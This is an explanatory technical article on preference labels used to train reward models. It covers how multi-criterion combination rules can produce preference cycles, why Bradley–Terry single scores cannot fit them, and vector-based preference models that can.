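# Preference labels built from several criteria, and the cycles they can contain

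## What are preference labels, and when do they form a cycle?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or a language model judged to be better. Companies that train chatbots collect these labels in bulk because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most of what people ask, but choosing between two finished answers is fairly easy. Developers use the labels to train reward models, which give each response a single score, and then use those scores to train the chatbot further. Evaluators use the labels to rank chatbots.

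Both uses assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that if response A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. But a set of labels can put A over B, B over C and C over A. This is a cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start. No assignment of a single score to each response can reproduce a cycle, as a few lines of arithmetic show.

### Collecting the labels

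Annotators work with quite different interfaces. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with such labels, describes an early Anthropic tool in which a worker talked with a model and then compared two candidate replies on an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. Five-point scales have a middle value for ties. The finer grades are usually discarded later. Anthropic's researchers, like others, reduced each answer to a win or loss before training a reward model on it. A win is also only relative, because the label records the less bad reply as the winner even if both replies are wrong.

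According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors supplied the human data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and every pair in the ranking became a label, so a ranking of four responses gives six labels and a ranking of nine gives 36. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a good part of any such data set depends on who labeled it.

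A preference label also depends on the criteria the annotators used. A criterion is one respect in which annotators rate or compare responses, such as honesty or helpfulness. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a data set from NVIDIA, annotators saw a prompt with two responses and first rated each response on a five-point scale for several criteria, including helpfulness and correctness. When annotators give only an overall preference, they weigh the criteria using their own judgment or the instructions. OpenAI's instructions put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A helpful but slightly false answer could therefore win a comparison in the training data and lose the same comparison in the final evaluation.

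LLM judges, which are language models that compare or score responses in place of a person, now do much of this work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But high agreement on single pairs does not guarantee a correct ranking. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a test in which LLM judges labelled pairs that people had already labelled. In some cases, the uncorrected LLM labels distorted the ranking of the chatbots.

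Whether preference labels can form a cycle depends on how they are collected. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and a person or rule must decide the comparisons between them separately. Annotators who see only two responses per prompt therefore can't produce one. If one person ranks all the responses, the labels taken from that ranking can't form a cycle either, because they follow its order. The same is true when a developer derives labels from one overall rating per response, because the ratings also put the responses in order.

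### From labels to scores

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalized it in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

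The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

In a reward model, a neural network computes r from the prompt and the response together, which means that it can also score responses that no annotator has seen. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies his textbook, derives the training rule. For each label the developer wants the model to give a high probability to the response that won, and this amounts to minimizing

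−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

averaged over all labels. The penalty is large when the loser has the higher score and shrinks towards zero as the winner pulls ahead.

On a leaderboard, the scored items are chatbots. Visitors to the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into rankings, according to its *FAQ*. Votes that a visitor casts after learning the chatbots' names do not count.

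Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, not a law of nature. In *Lecture 8*, he says the use of one score rests on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that preferences satisfying a few axioms, including transitivity, can be represented by a single utility function. In his view, the preferences that developers collect satisfy essentially none of these axioms. They drift, depend on framing, and reduce many criteria to one number. He adds that they can be intransitive when the material is complex, but this is his judgement, and he does not measure how often it happens.

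### A cycle beside a clear winner

Suppose that someone compares every pair among four responses to one prompt, with these results:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | wins | loses | loses |
| **B** | loses | – | wins | loses |
| **C** | wins | loses | – | loses |
| **D** | wins | wins | wins | – |

A, B and C form a cycle, and D beats all three. D is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in pairwise comparison. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who studied the idea in 1785. In an election, as the Democracy Reform Primer Series explains, the Condorcet winner is the candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival, and there may be no such candidate.

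So a set of responses that contains a cycle may or may not have a best response. D is the best of these four, which is enough for someone who only needs to send the user one response, but the other three can't be ranked from second to fourth. If D is removed, there is no best response, because each remaining response loses to another. The nearest thing to a winner is then the von Neumann winner, which is a probability mixture of responses.

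### Why single scores cannot reproduce a cycle

Take the three labels A over B, B over C and C over A, and add up the score differences that go with them:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the three differences always sum to zero. A Bradley–Terry model can give each of the three winners a probability above 50% only if all three differences are positive, which is impossible because positive numbers cannot sum to zero. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the same point with inequalities: r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) imply r(A) > r(C). More data or a larger network would not help, because the limit comes from giving each response a single number. Models that give each response a vector can avoid it.

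The Bradley–Terry model can fail to fit preferences even when they contain no cycle. Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. Because score differences add, the odds multiply, and the model predicts that annotators choose A over C at odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. If they choose A over C only 70% of the time, their preferences are still transitive, but the model cannot match all three figures. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), scores that fit perfectly exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Cyclic preferences always break this condition, but many transitive ones do too, so a poor Bradley–Terry fit doesn't prove that there is a cycle.

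The model tightly constrains the pairwise probabilities. Fang and colleagues note that n items have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, while the model has only n−1 adjustable numbers. For the four responses in the table, that is six probabilities and three adjustable numbers. Having so few numbers to fit is a large part of the model's appeal, because it lets a developer estimate a whole ranking from a small share of the possible comparisons.

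### How accurate can a reward model be on a cycle?

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. On a cycle, the highest possible accuracy is well below 100%.

If A, B and C have three different scores, the scores put them in one of six orders. The orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each agree with two of the three labels. A-B-C, for instance, agrees with A over B and B over C but not with C over A. The reversed orders each agree with one label. No order agrees with all three, so the best possible accuracy is 66.7% and the worst is 33.3%. An order picked at random averages 50%. If all three scores are equal, breaking the ties by coin flips also averages 50%.

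Training on only one cycle of three responses pushes the model towards giving all three the same score. The penalty −log σ(z) curves upwards, and the three score differences must average zero, so the average penalty is lowest when every difference is zero. The model then gives each response in a pair a 50% probability of being preferred. A real network will hardly ever produce exact ties, so its measured accuracy on that cycle depends on tiny leftover differences between scores.

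This matters for reading published results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on four data sets of cycles and reported accuracies of 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. They compare this performance to random guessing. But three of the four figures lie closer to 66.7% than to 50%, so on those sets the reward models did most of what any strict scoring could do. (The ceiling holds exactly only where a test set contains all three labels of each cycle. If one is missing, the remaining two no longer conflict.)

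Adding the fourth response from the table, D, raises the highest accuracy a model can reach to 83.3%. A model that gives D the highest score gets D's three wins right and can get two of the three labels in the cycle right, for a total of five out of six. If it gives A, B and C the same score, below D's, it gets an expected 4.5 out of six, or 75%. In both cases the model has found the best response, and all its errors are in comparisons between responses that D beats.

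Two data sets can both have a ceiling of 83.3% even if one has a clear best response for every prompt and the other has none. Suppose the results change so that A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Every response now loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner. The order A-B-C-D still gets five of the six comparisons right, missing only D over A.

### Cycles in judgements and cycles from a rule

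The word "cycle" covers two different findings. In one, a judge picks the better response overall in each of three pairs, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a finding about the judge, but a weak one if the judge compared each pair only once. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge who tossed a fair coin each time would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. Evidence of a cyclic preference has to show that the same cycle persists when the judge repeats the comparisons.

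Researchers disagree about whether people have such preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states flatly that human preferences exhibit cycles, and attributes them to different criteria dominating different comparisons. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), a psychology review, reexamined an experiment that Tversky published in 1969, along with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of individuals violating transitivity was lacking.

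In the other case, a researcher constructs the cycle. Zhang and colleagues started from responses already rated separately for honesty, helpfulness and other criteria. They looked for triples in which, for example, A is rated above B for honesty, B above C for helpfulness, and C above A for honesty. They then used A over B, B over C and C over A as the preference labels. The ratings and the differences between them are real, but the cycle appears only because the researchers used one criterion for some pairs and another for the rest. Such a cycle can arise even when every judge would rank the three responses in a consistent order if asked for overall verdicts.

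## How are labels built from several criteria, and which rules produce cycles?

Zhang and colleagues built their cycles from the separate ratings in UltraFeedback, a public data set of chatbot responses that GPT-4 rated on four criteria. A researcher who wants one preference label for each pair of responses has to choose a combination rule, which turns the ratings into labels. Some combination rules can produce cycles from such ratings, while others never can. Two rules that both sound reasonable turn the same nine ratings into opposite cycles.

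### What UltraFeedback contains

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six existing data sets. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and had each write a response. To vary the responses, they also gave the models randomly chosen principles to follow, each written for one of the criteria.

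GPT-4 then rated the 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria:

- instruction following: whether the response does what the prompt asks
- truthfulness: whether it fits the facts and the prompt, without contradicting itself
- honesty: whether it expresses doubt where the model doesn't know
- helpfulness: whether it is useful, correct and informative

An answer can get different ratings for truthfulness and honesty, even though the two sound alike. A wrong answer with a frank warning that it may be wrong should get a low rating for truthfulness but could still get a good one for honesty.

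Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description of each score and required a reason for each rating. They showed it all four responses to a prompt at once so that it would apply the same standard to all of them. As a result, a response has the same honesty rating whichever of the other three it is compared with. So on any single criterion, the ratings rank the four responses, perhaps with ties, and can't form a cycle.

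A judge can also compare two responses directly on each criterion. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) contains a prompt for UltraFeedback in which a language model picks the better of two responses on each criterion, including honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Because the model judges each pair independently, even its choices on honesty alone could form a cycle.

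Cui and colleagues trained their reward model on the average of the four ratings. They also trained a version on an overall score, which GPT-4 gave each response separately while critiquing it. The two versions predicted human preferences about equally well on three test sets. On the fourth, which consists of questions answered with the help of web search, the version trained on averaged ratings did better, at 65.2% against 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate criteria give a more precise assessment, or that GPT-4 was more consistent when it saw all four responses together. The two versions differed in both respects, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

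Researchers can replace or check the labels that come with these responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, kept UltraFeedback's prompts and responses but relabelled the pairs with PairRM, a separate preference model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, trained on GPT-4's labels but compared them with scores from another method, treating weak agreement as a sign of a possible labelling mistake. Two studies that report results on UltraFeedback may therefore have trained on different preference labels.

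### One table, several sets of labels

Suppose that a judge has rated three responses to one prompt on three of the criteria:

| | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the three responses ranks first on one criterion, second on another and last on the remaining one. Their average ranks are all 2, so every pair is tied and averaging produces no labels.

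**Fixed weights** can break the ties. If honesty counts for 50%, truthfulness for 30% and helpfulness for 20%, the totals are 2.2 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.7 for C. If the weights are 20%, 50% and 30%, the totals are 1.7, 2.2 and 2.1, which changes the order to B, C, A. The developer's choice of weights determines which response wins, but any fixed weights produce an order (or a tie) rather than a cycle.

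**A majority of criteria** gives a cycle. A beats B on honesty and helpfulness and loses on truthfulness. B beats C on honesty and truthfulness. C beats A on truthfulness and helpfulness. Each response wins one comparison by two criteria to one and loses the other by the same margin, so the labels are A over B, B over C and C over A. (With UltraFeedback's four criteria, a majority rule would also need some way to settle two-to-two splits.)

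**A strict priority order** avoids the cycle. If honesty decides and the other criteria only break ties, the order is A, B, C, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters match. But a small and sensible-looking change to this rule can make it cycle. Ratings are noisy, and a developer may not want a one-point gap in honesty to settle anything. So suppose that honesty decides only when the gap is at least two points, and that helpfulness decides otherwise. The ratings in the table happen not to cycle under this rule, but these do:

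| | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | 3 | 1 |
| **Q** | 2 | 2 |
| **R** | 1 | 3 |

P beats R on honesty because the gap is two points. R beats Q and Q beats P on helpfulness because the honesty gap in each pair is only one point. The example follows one in the psychologist Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which an employer picks the more intelligent of two job applicants, or the more experienced one if their test scores are close. Tversky based experiments with people on this rule, though *Transitivity of preferences* disputes his interpretation of the results.

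**One criterion per simulated user** also produces a majority cycle when the labels are pooled. Some data sets contain labels from simulated users who each care about one criterion. Here the honesty user would rank the responses A, B, C, the truthfulness user B, C, A, and the helpfulness user C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but if a developer pools the labels and discards the record of who gave them, two thirds of the labels on each pair follow the cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which voters with consistent rankings produce a cyclic majority.

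In the pooled labels every response wins three of its six comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on them gives all three the same score, as the average did. The scores therefore don't show that the labels contain a cycle. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues credit earlier work with the general result that training a Bradley–Terry model on labels from people with different hidden priorities amounts to using the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks options by how many comparisons they win.

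**Choosing the criterion separately for each pair** lets a researcher get either cycle or any ranking of A, B and C from these ratings. If honesty decides between A and B, truthfulness between B and C, and helpfulness between C and A, the labels form the same cycle as the majority did. If truthfulness decides between A and B, helpfulness between B and C, and honesty between C and A, the labels form the reverse cycle, with B over A, A over C and C over B. Of the 27 ways to assign the three criteria to the three pairs, eight give the first cycle, one gives the reverse, and 18 give ordinary rankings, with each of the six possible orders appearing at least once. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of rule for their cyclic test sets.

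The switching can also happen automatically. In *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a preference as a weighted combination of judgements on several criteria, but object that nobody can determine the weights. They propose letting the most critical criterion settle a comparison, and train an LLM judge to start with the criteria on which the two responses' scores differ most. This is reasonable because a wide gap is less likely to be a rating error.

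However, the rule that the widest gap decides, taken literally, produces a cycle on the first table. The widest gap between A and B is two points on truthfulness, in B's favour. Between B and C it is two points on helpfulness, in C's favour, and between A and C it is two points on honesty, in A's favour. The labels are therefore B over A, A over C and C over B, each the opposite of the label the majority rule gives.

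### Why fixed weights cannot produce a cycle

Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for A's ratings on the three criteria and w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights. A's total is

u(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃,

and A beats B when u(A) is larger than u(B). Each response then has a single score, and labels that follow single scores can't form a cycle. As Tversky points out, this doesn't depend on the addition. A developer could multiply the ratings, take the lowest one or feed them all into a neural network, and the labels would still be transitive as long as the result is one number per response.

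To rule out cycles, each response has to keep the same total in every comparison. The weights can change from one prompt to the next, for instance to emphasize truthfulness for medical questions, because a cycle only involves responses to the same prompt. But they have to stay the same for every pair within a prompt. A developer can also discard close calls, for instance by keeping only the labels where the totals differ by more than half a point, and the remaining labels still can't form a cycle.

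### When comparing criterion by criterion stays transitive

The weighted sum has a second form. Instead of totalling each response first, a judge can look at the gap on each criterion, multiply it by the weight and add up the results:

u(A) − u(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃).

The two procedures always agree. Tversky thought the second was often closer to how people choose, because it is easier to say how much more intelligent one applicant is than another than to combine intelligence and emotional stability in one assessment. But a person who works with gaps need not treat them in proportion. A two-point gap might feel four times as important as a one-point gap, or barely more important. Tversky's additive-difference model allows for this by applying a function φ to each gap before adding. A beats B when

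φ₁(a₁ − b₁) + φ₂(a₂ − b₂) + φ₃(a₃ − b₃) > 0.

Each φ is continuous and rises with the gap, and φ(−d) = −φ(d), so that A's advantage over B counts exactly as much as B's disadvantage against A. (In the full model, the ratings can first be converted to subjective values on each criterion.) Tversky proved when this model is transitive:

- With one criterion, it always is.
- With two criteria, it is transitive if and only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of scale, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t.
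- With three or more criteria, it is transitive if and only if every φ is a straight line, φ(d) = td.

With two criteria, one direction is easy to check. If both criteria use the same function φ, A beats B when φ(a₁ − b₁) > −φ(a₂ − b₂). The right-hand side equals φ(b₂ − a₂), and φ rises with the gap, so the condition reduces to a₁ − b₁ > b₂ − a₂, or equivalently a₁ + a₂ > b₁ + b₂. The label therefore depends only on whether A or B has the larger total.

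With three criteria, φ can affect the labels. Tversky's proof uses the fact that, under transitivity, if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. On each criterion, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. Once the criteria are on a common scale, this forces φ(d) + φ(e) = φ(d + e) for all gaps d and e. The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are straight lines through zero. So whenever the additive-difference model is transitive, it gives the same labels as some weighted sum.

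In the first table, A, B and C tie only if φ is a straight line. A curved φ produces a cycle, and the direction of the cycle depends on the curve. If φ squares each gap and keeps its sign, large gaps get extra weight. Comparing A with B then gives +1 for honesty, −4 for truthfulness and +1 for helpfulness, a total of −2, so B wins. By the same calculation, C beats B and A beats C. If φ instead takes the square root of each gap and keeps its sign, large gaps get less weight. The total for A against B becomes 1 − 1.41 + 1 = 0.59, so A wins, and the other two results reverse as well.

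This also explains why the majority rule and the widest-gap rule gave opposite cycles. The rule becomes a majority vote when φ is so flat that every gap counts the same, and the widest gap outweighs the others when φ is steep enough. Both are extreme cases just outside the theorem, which requires φ to be continuous and rising. Tversky similarly treats the employer's threshold as an extreme curve that ignores small gaps.

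The theorem guarantees only that a cycle exists somewhere in the full range of possible ratings, so a curved rule may produce no cycle among three responses to an ordinary prompt. In Tversky's model, the judge can use all the information in every comparison and still produce a cycle. He stresses that most earlier explanations relied instead on people switching attention from one criterion to another.

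### Does "scalarizing" cause cycles?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Back to Blackwell* that two common sources of cyclic preferences are inconsistent rankings on a single criterion and "scalarizing" several criteria into a single metric. They cite Tversky for the claim about scalarizing.

To scalarize usually means to turn several numbers about something into one. Tversky's paper shows that this cannot cause a cycle if each response gets its own number. The cycles he describes come from people and rules that compare two options criterion by criterion, without scoring either option on its own.

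Zhang, Yu and colleagues apply the claim to reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. An LLM judge scores a response on each item of a checklist written for the prompt, and another language model supplies weights that combine the item scores into one reward per response. They write that this weighting can lead to intransitivity. By Tversky's argument, it can't if the weights are the same for every response to the prompt and each response keeps its reward. If the judge rescored the responses before every comparison, chance variation in the scores could produce a cycle, but the weighting would not be the cause. Bad weights can rank the wrong response first, but that is a separate problem from intransitivity.

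The claim is more plausible if "a single metric" means one verdict per pair. In an experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, an LLM judge compared two responses either on the whole checklist at once, giving a single overall preference, or on one item at a time. Both kinds of preference contained cycles, but the overall preferences contained more. One might expect this from Tversky's theorem, because a judge comparing two responses side by side can exaggerate large gaps, ignore small ones or let different items decide different pairs. The experiment is evidence that overall verdicts on pairs can cycle, but it did not test per-response scores, because both versions of the judge compared pairs.

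### How often would random ratings produce a cycle?

The number of cycles each rule would produce from random ratings is a useful baseline. Suppose each of three criteria ranks A, B and C in one of the six possible orders, chosen at random and independently of the other criteria. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations, few enough to count.

| Combination rule | Share of random cases with a cycle |
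|---|---|
| Average or fixed weights | 0% |
| Strict priority order | 0% |
| Majority of criteria | 5.6% (12 of 216) |
| A criterion drawn at random for each pair | 16.7% on average |
| A different criterion for each pair, fixed in advance | 25% (54 of 216) |
| Any criterion for each pair, chosen after seeing the ratings | 80.6% (174 of 216) |

With three criteria, a majority puts A over B, B over C and C over A only if one criterion ranks the responses A-B-C, another B-C-A and the third C-A-B. These rankings can be assigned to the three criteria in six ways, and the reverse cycle adds six more, so 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, that is a rate of about 5.6%, which rises only to about 8.8% with a very large odd number of criteria.

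When a different criterion decides each pair, the three labels are independent, like three fair coin tosses, and they form a cycle a quarter of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, honesty decides two pairs and helpfulness decides the third. Under the same assumptions, this would produce a cycle a sixth of the time, because the two honesty labels have to fit a single honesty ranking.

A researcher who is allowed to see the ratings first, and then choose for each pair whichever criterion gives the label they want, can find a cycle in four out of five random cases (last row of the table). They fail only when all three criteria agree on which response is best, or all three agree on which is worst.

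The rates in the table are baselines, not estimates for real data. Criteria often agree, because an answer full of mistakes is seldom helpful, and perfect agreement would make every rate zero. Ties, which are common on a five-point scale, also complicate the count. Still, the spread from 0% to 80.6% comes entirely from the combination rule. A count of cycles in such a data set is hard to interpret without knowing which rule the researcher used and whether they chose the criteria before or after looking at the ratings.

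### What happens when the label states the criterion?

The cycle from switching criteria disappears if each label records which criterion decided it. "A over B for honesty", "B over C for truthfulness" and "C over A for helpfulness" use different criteria, so there is no reason to expect them to form one ranking. Each criterion still gives a clear order, which is A-B-C for honesty, B-C-A for truthfulness and C-A-B for helpfulness.

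The arithmetic changes too. A reward model that reads the criterion together with the prompt can give a response a different score for each criterion. The three differences that an ordinary reward model can't make positive at the same time are now

r(A, honesty) − r(B, honesty),
r(B, truthfulness) − r(C, truthfulness),
r(C, helpfulness) − r(A, helpfulness).

No score appears twice, so none cancel and the sum doesn't have to be zero. The ratings in the first table would work as scores, giving differences of 1, 1 and 1. The reward model can therefore fit all three labels by producing one number at a time, and doesn't need a vector for each response.

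Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a data set to test whether models use a stated criterion. The data set is called RPR, for "reasonable preference reversal". Each item has one prompt, two responses and two criteria, and the preferred response depends on the criterion. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response about vitamins and the history of the dish should be preferred if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and a response about sales if it is the economic impact on the food industry. A second version replaces the criterion with a scenario, such as a student writing for a nutrition class or one entering a business competition.

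The training set has 10,167 of these paired items and the test set has 1,000, with no prompts in common. Because every preference has a matching reversal, a model that ignores the criterion should get about half the labels right. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

| Model | No criterion | Criterion stated | Scenario stated |
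|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 51.8% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

UltraRM, the reward model that Cui and colleagues built, was not trained on these labels but still matched most of them when given the criterion. The model in the last row was trained on items that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the same way as the test items, so its result is less impressive than it looks. Pitis and colleagues also say they deliberately made the items rather easy to keep the labels valid.

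They found that models do not always follow a stated criterion. They took comparisons from two other data sets and added the instruction that a good response should be nonsensical and its rating random, which should reduce agreement with the original labels to 50%. On one of the sets, Prometheus-2, a model built to judge responses against a given criterion, still agreed with the labels 87.6% of the time. When the instruction asked for high ratings for bad responses, Llama 3 Instruct (8B) agreed with the original labels 86.5% of the time on the same set. The Mistral model trained on RPR agreed 54.2% of the time under the first instruction and 29.3% under the second. So although stating the criterion removes the contradiction from the labels, a model that ignores the criterion will reintroduce it.

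RPR has two responses per prompt, so it contains no cycles of three. Its contradictions are reversals, where A is preferred to B under one criterion and B to A under another. RPR shows that reward models can learn to change a preference when the criterion changes. They would need to do this on a constructed cycle, but RPR doesn't test them on one.

Users rarely state their criteria. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a likely criterion from the prompt and the two responses for 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena. These guesses raised the accuracy of the Mistral model trained on RPR only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen and could infer a criterion that explained the choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%. That figure is inflated because the criterion reveals part of the answer, but it suggests that most of the difficulty lies in finding the criterion.

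It was easier when the same preferences applied to many prompts. In another test, GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the RPR test set five times, each time as a different imaginary user. The model averaged 52.8% without any information about the user and 80.3% with the user's profile. It reached 76.2% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from 32 of the user's labels.

If the criterion stays unknown, the developer again has to combine several criteria. Pitis and colleagues define a response's overall score as the average of its scores under each possible context, weighted by how likely that context is given the prompt. The weights depend on the prompt, not on which two responses are compared, so this is another fixed weighted sum and its labels can't form a cycle.

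## How can a preference model represent a cycle?

A reward model that isn't given the criterion assigns each response one score, and no set of single scores can fit a cycle. Researchers have addressed this in two ways. Some models take both responses together as input and output a preference between them. Others process each response separately, as a reward model does, but assign it a vector instead of a score and calculate the preference from the two vectors.

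### Reading both responses together

PairRM, the model that Sun and colleagues used to relabel UltraFeedback, takes the prompt and two answers as a single text and outputs its confidence that one answer is better than the other. It comes from *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), which used it to pick the best of several chatbots' answers. The paper compares answers in pairs because good chatbots often give answers that differ only slightly, and even people find it hard to grade such answers one at a time. That reason is unrelated to cycles, but because PairRM evaluates each pair separately, it can put A over B, B over C and C over A.

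Comparing responses in pairs takes more runs than scoring each one separately with a reward model. K responses form K(K−1)/2 pairs, and Jiang and colleagues ran their model on every pair in both orders, for a total of K(K−1) runs. For the 11 chatbots in their experiments, that is 110 runs per prompt, while a reward model needs 11. With 100 responses, it would be 9,900 runs instead of 100.

They ran both orders because swapping the two answers can change the verdict. Language models encode the position of each word in the text, so they process the first and second answers differently. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to make the model more consistent, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the output of such models remains highly asymmetric. Subtracting one result from the other removes the asymmetry but requires a second run.

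Jiang and colleagues also offer a shortcut that needs only K−1 comparisons. It goes through the list, comparing the best answer so far with the next one and keeping the winner. On a cycle of three, this always picks the last answer on the list, because the winner of any pair loses to the third answer. For example, if A is compared with B first, A wins and then loses to C. Since the procedure shuffles the list beforehand, it picks a member of the cycle at random.

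### A vector for each response

The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues avoids the extra runs. It processes each response once, together with the prompt, and outputs a vector of 2k numbers. Comparing two responses then takes only a few multiplications.

In the simplest case each response gets two numbers, (a, b), which one can picture as an arrow drawn from the centre of a page. To compare A with B, the model first turns A's arrow anticlockwise by 90 degrees, which changes (a, b) into (−b, a). The matrix R that does this has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The model then takes the inner product with B's arrow, meaning that it multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results:

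s(A over B) = ⟨Rv(A), v(B)⟩ = a(A)·b(B) − b(A)·a(B).

This score replaces r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley–Terry model, so the probability of preferring A to B is σ(s). Swapping A and B changes the score's sign but not its size, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities of A over B and B over A therefore always add up to 100%, which a pair model doesn't guarantee.

When both arrows have length 1, the score equals the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise. A therefore beats every response that lies within the next half-turn and loses to every response in the other half. Three arrows spread evenly around the circle form a cycle:

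| | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0° | (1, 0) |
| **B** | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| **C** | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) |

For A against B, the formula gives 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, which is sin 120°. B against C and C against A give the same score, because each step is another 120°. Since σ(0.866) is about 0.70, the model gives A over B, B over C and C over A a probability of about 70% each. The three scores add up to 2.6, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model they would have to add up to zero.

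Longer cycles work the same way, but neighbouring arrows are closer together. With 12 evenly spaced responses, neighbouring arrows are 30° apart, which gives a score of 0.5 and a probability of 62%.

### Several planes and a scale gate

Zhang and colleagues fix the length of every vector at 1 to keep training stable. With only two numbers per response, this would limit the score to 1 and the probability to 73%, which is too low when nearly everyone prefers the same response. But in training they divide each score by 0.1, which alone would raise the 70% in the example to 99.98%.

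The second adjustment is a scale gate. A vector of 2k numbers consists of k pairs of coordinates, each with its own plane. The gate reads the prompt and gives each plane a weight λ of zero or more. The total score is

s = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λₖsₖ,

where s₁ is the score in the first plane, and so on. In a GPM with one plane, the gate can only make the model more or less confident. With several planes it can also change the winner. If A leads B by 0.5 in one plane and trails by 0.4 in another, A wins when the weights are equal, but B wins if the second plane counts double.

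Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes come to represent different ways responses vary, such as in helpfulness or style, and that the gate adjusts each plane's importance to the prompt. This is possible, but the training labels record only which response won, so nothing ties a plane to a named criterion. The gate and the fixed length may not be essential, since versions of the GPM without one or both sometimes scored higher on a standard benchmark.

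Later work uses simpler versions. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives each response 16 numbers, or eight planes, and replaces the gate with a single learned scale for all prompts. That scale affects the model's confidence but never which response it prefers. Five such models, all trained on the same small language model, each agreed with the reference labels on 74% to 75% of comparisons in held-out UltraFeedback data.

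*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the mathematics, which predates language models, to a generalization of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. Lambert gives the original theory as the basis for using one score per response. The generalization allows cycles because it replaces the single utility function with a skew-symmetric function of two options.

### Is the Bradley–Terry model a special case?

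Zhang and colleagues show that the GPM contains the Bradley–Terry model. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the score for A against B is r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), which is the difference between two rewards. All the arrows then end on a horizontal line above the centre of the page, so they point into the upper half and can't spread all the way around the centre, as a cycle requires.

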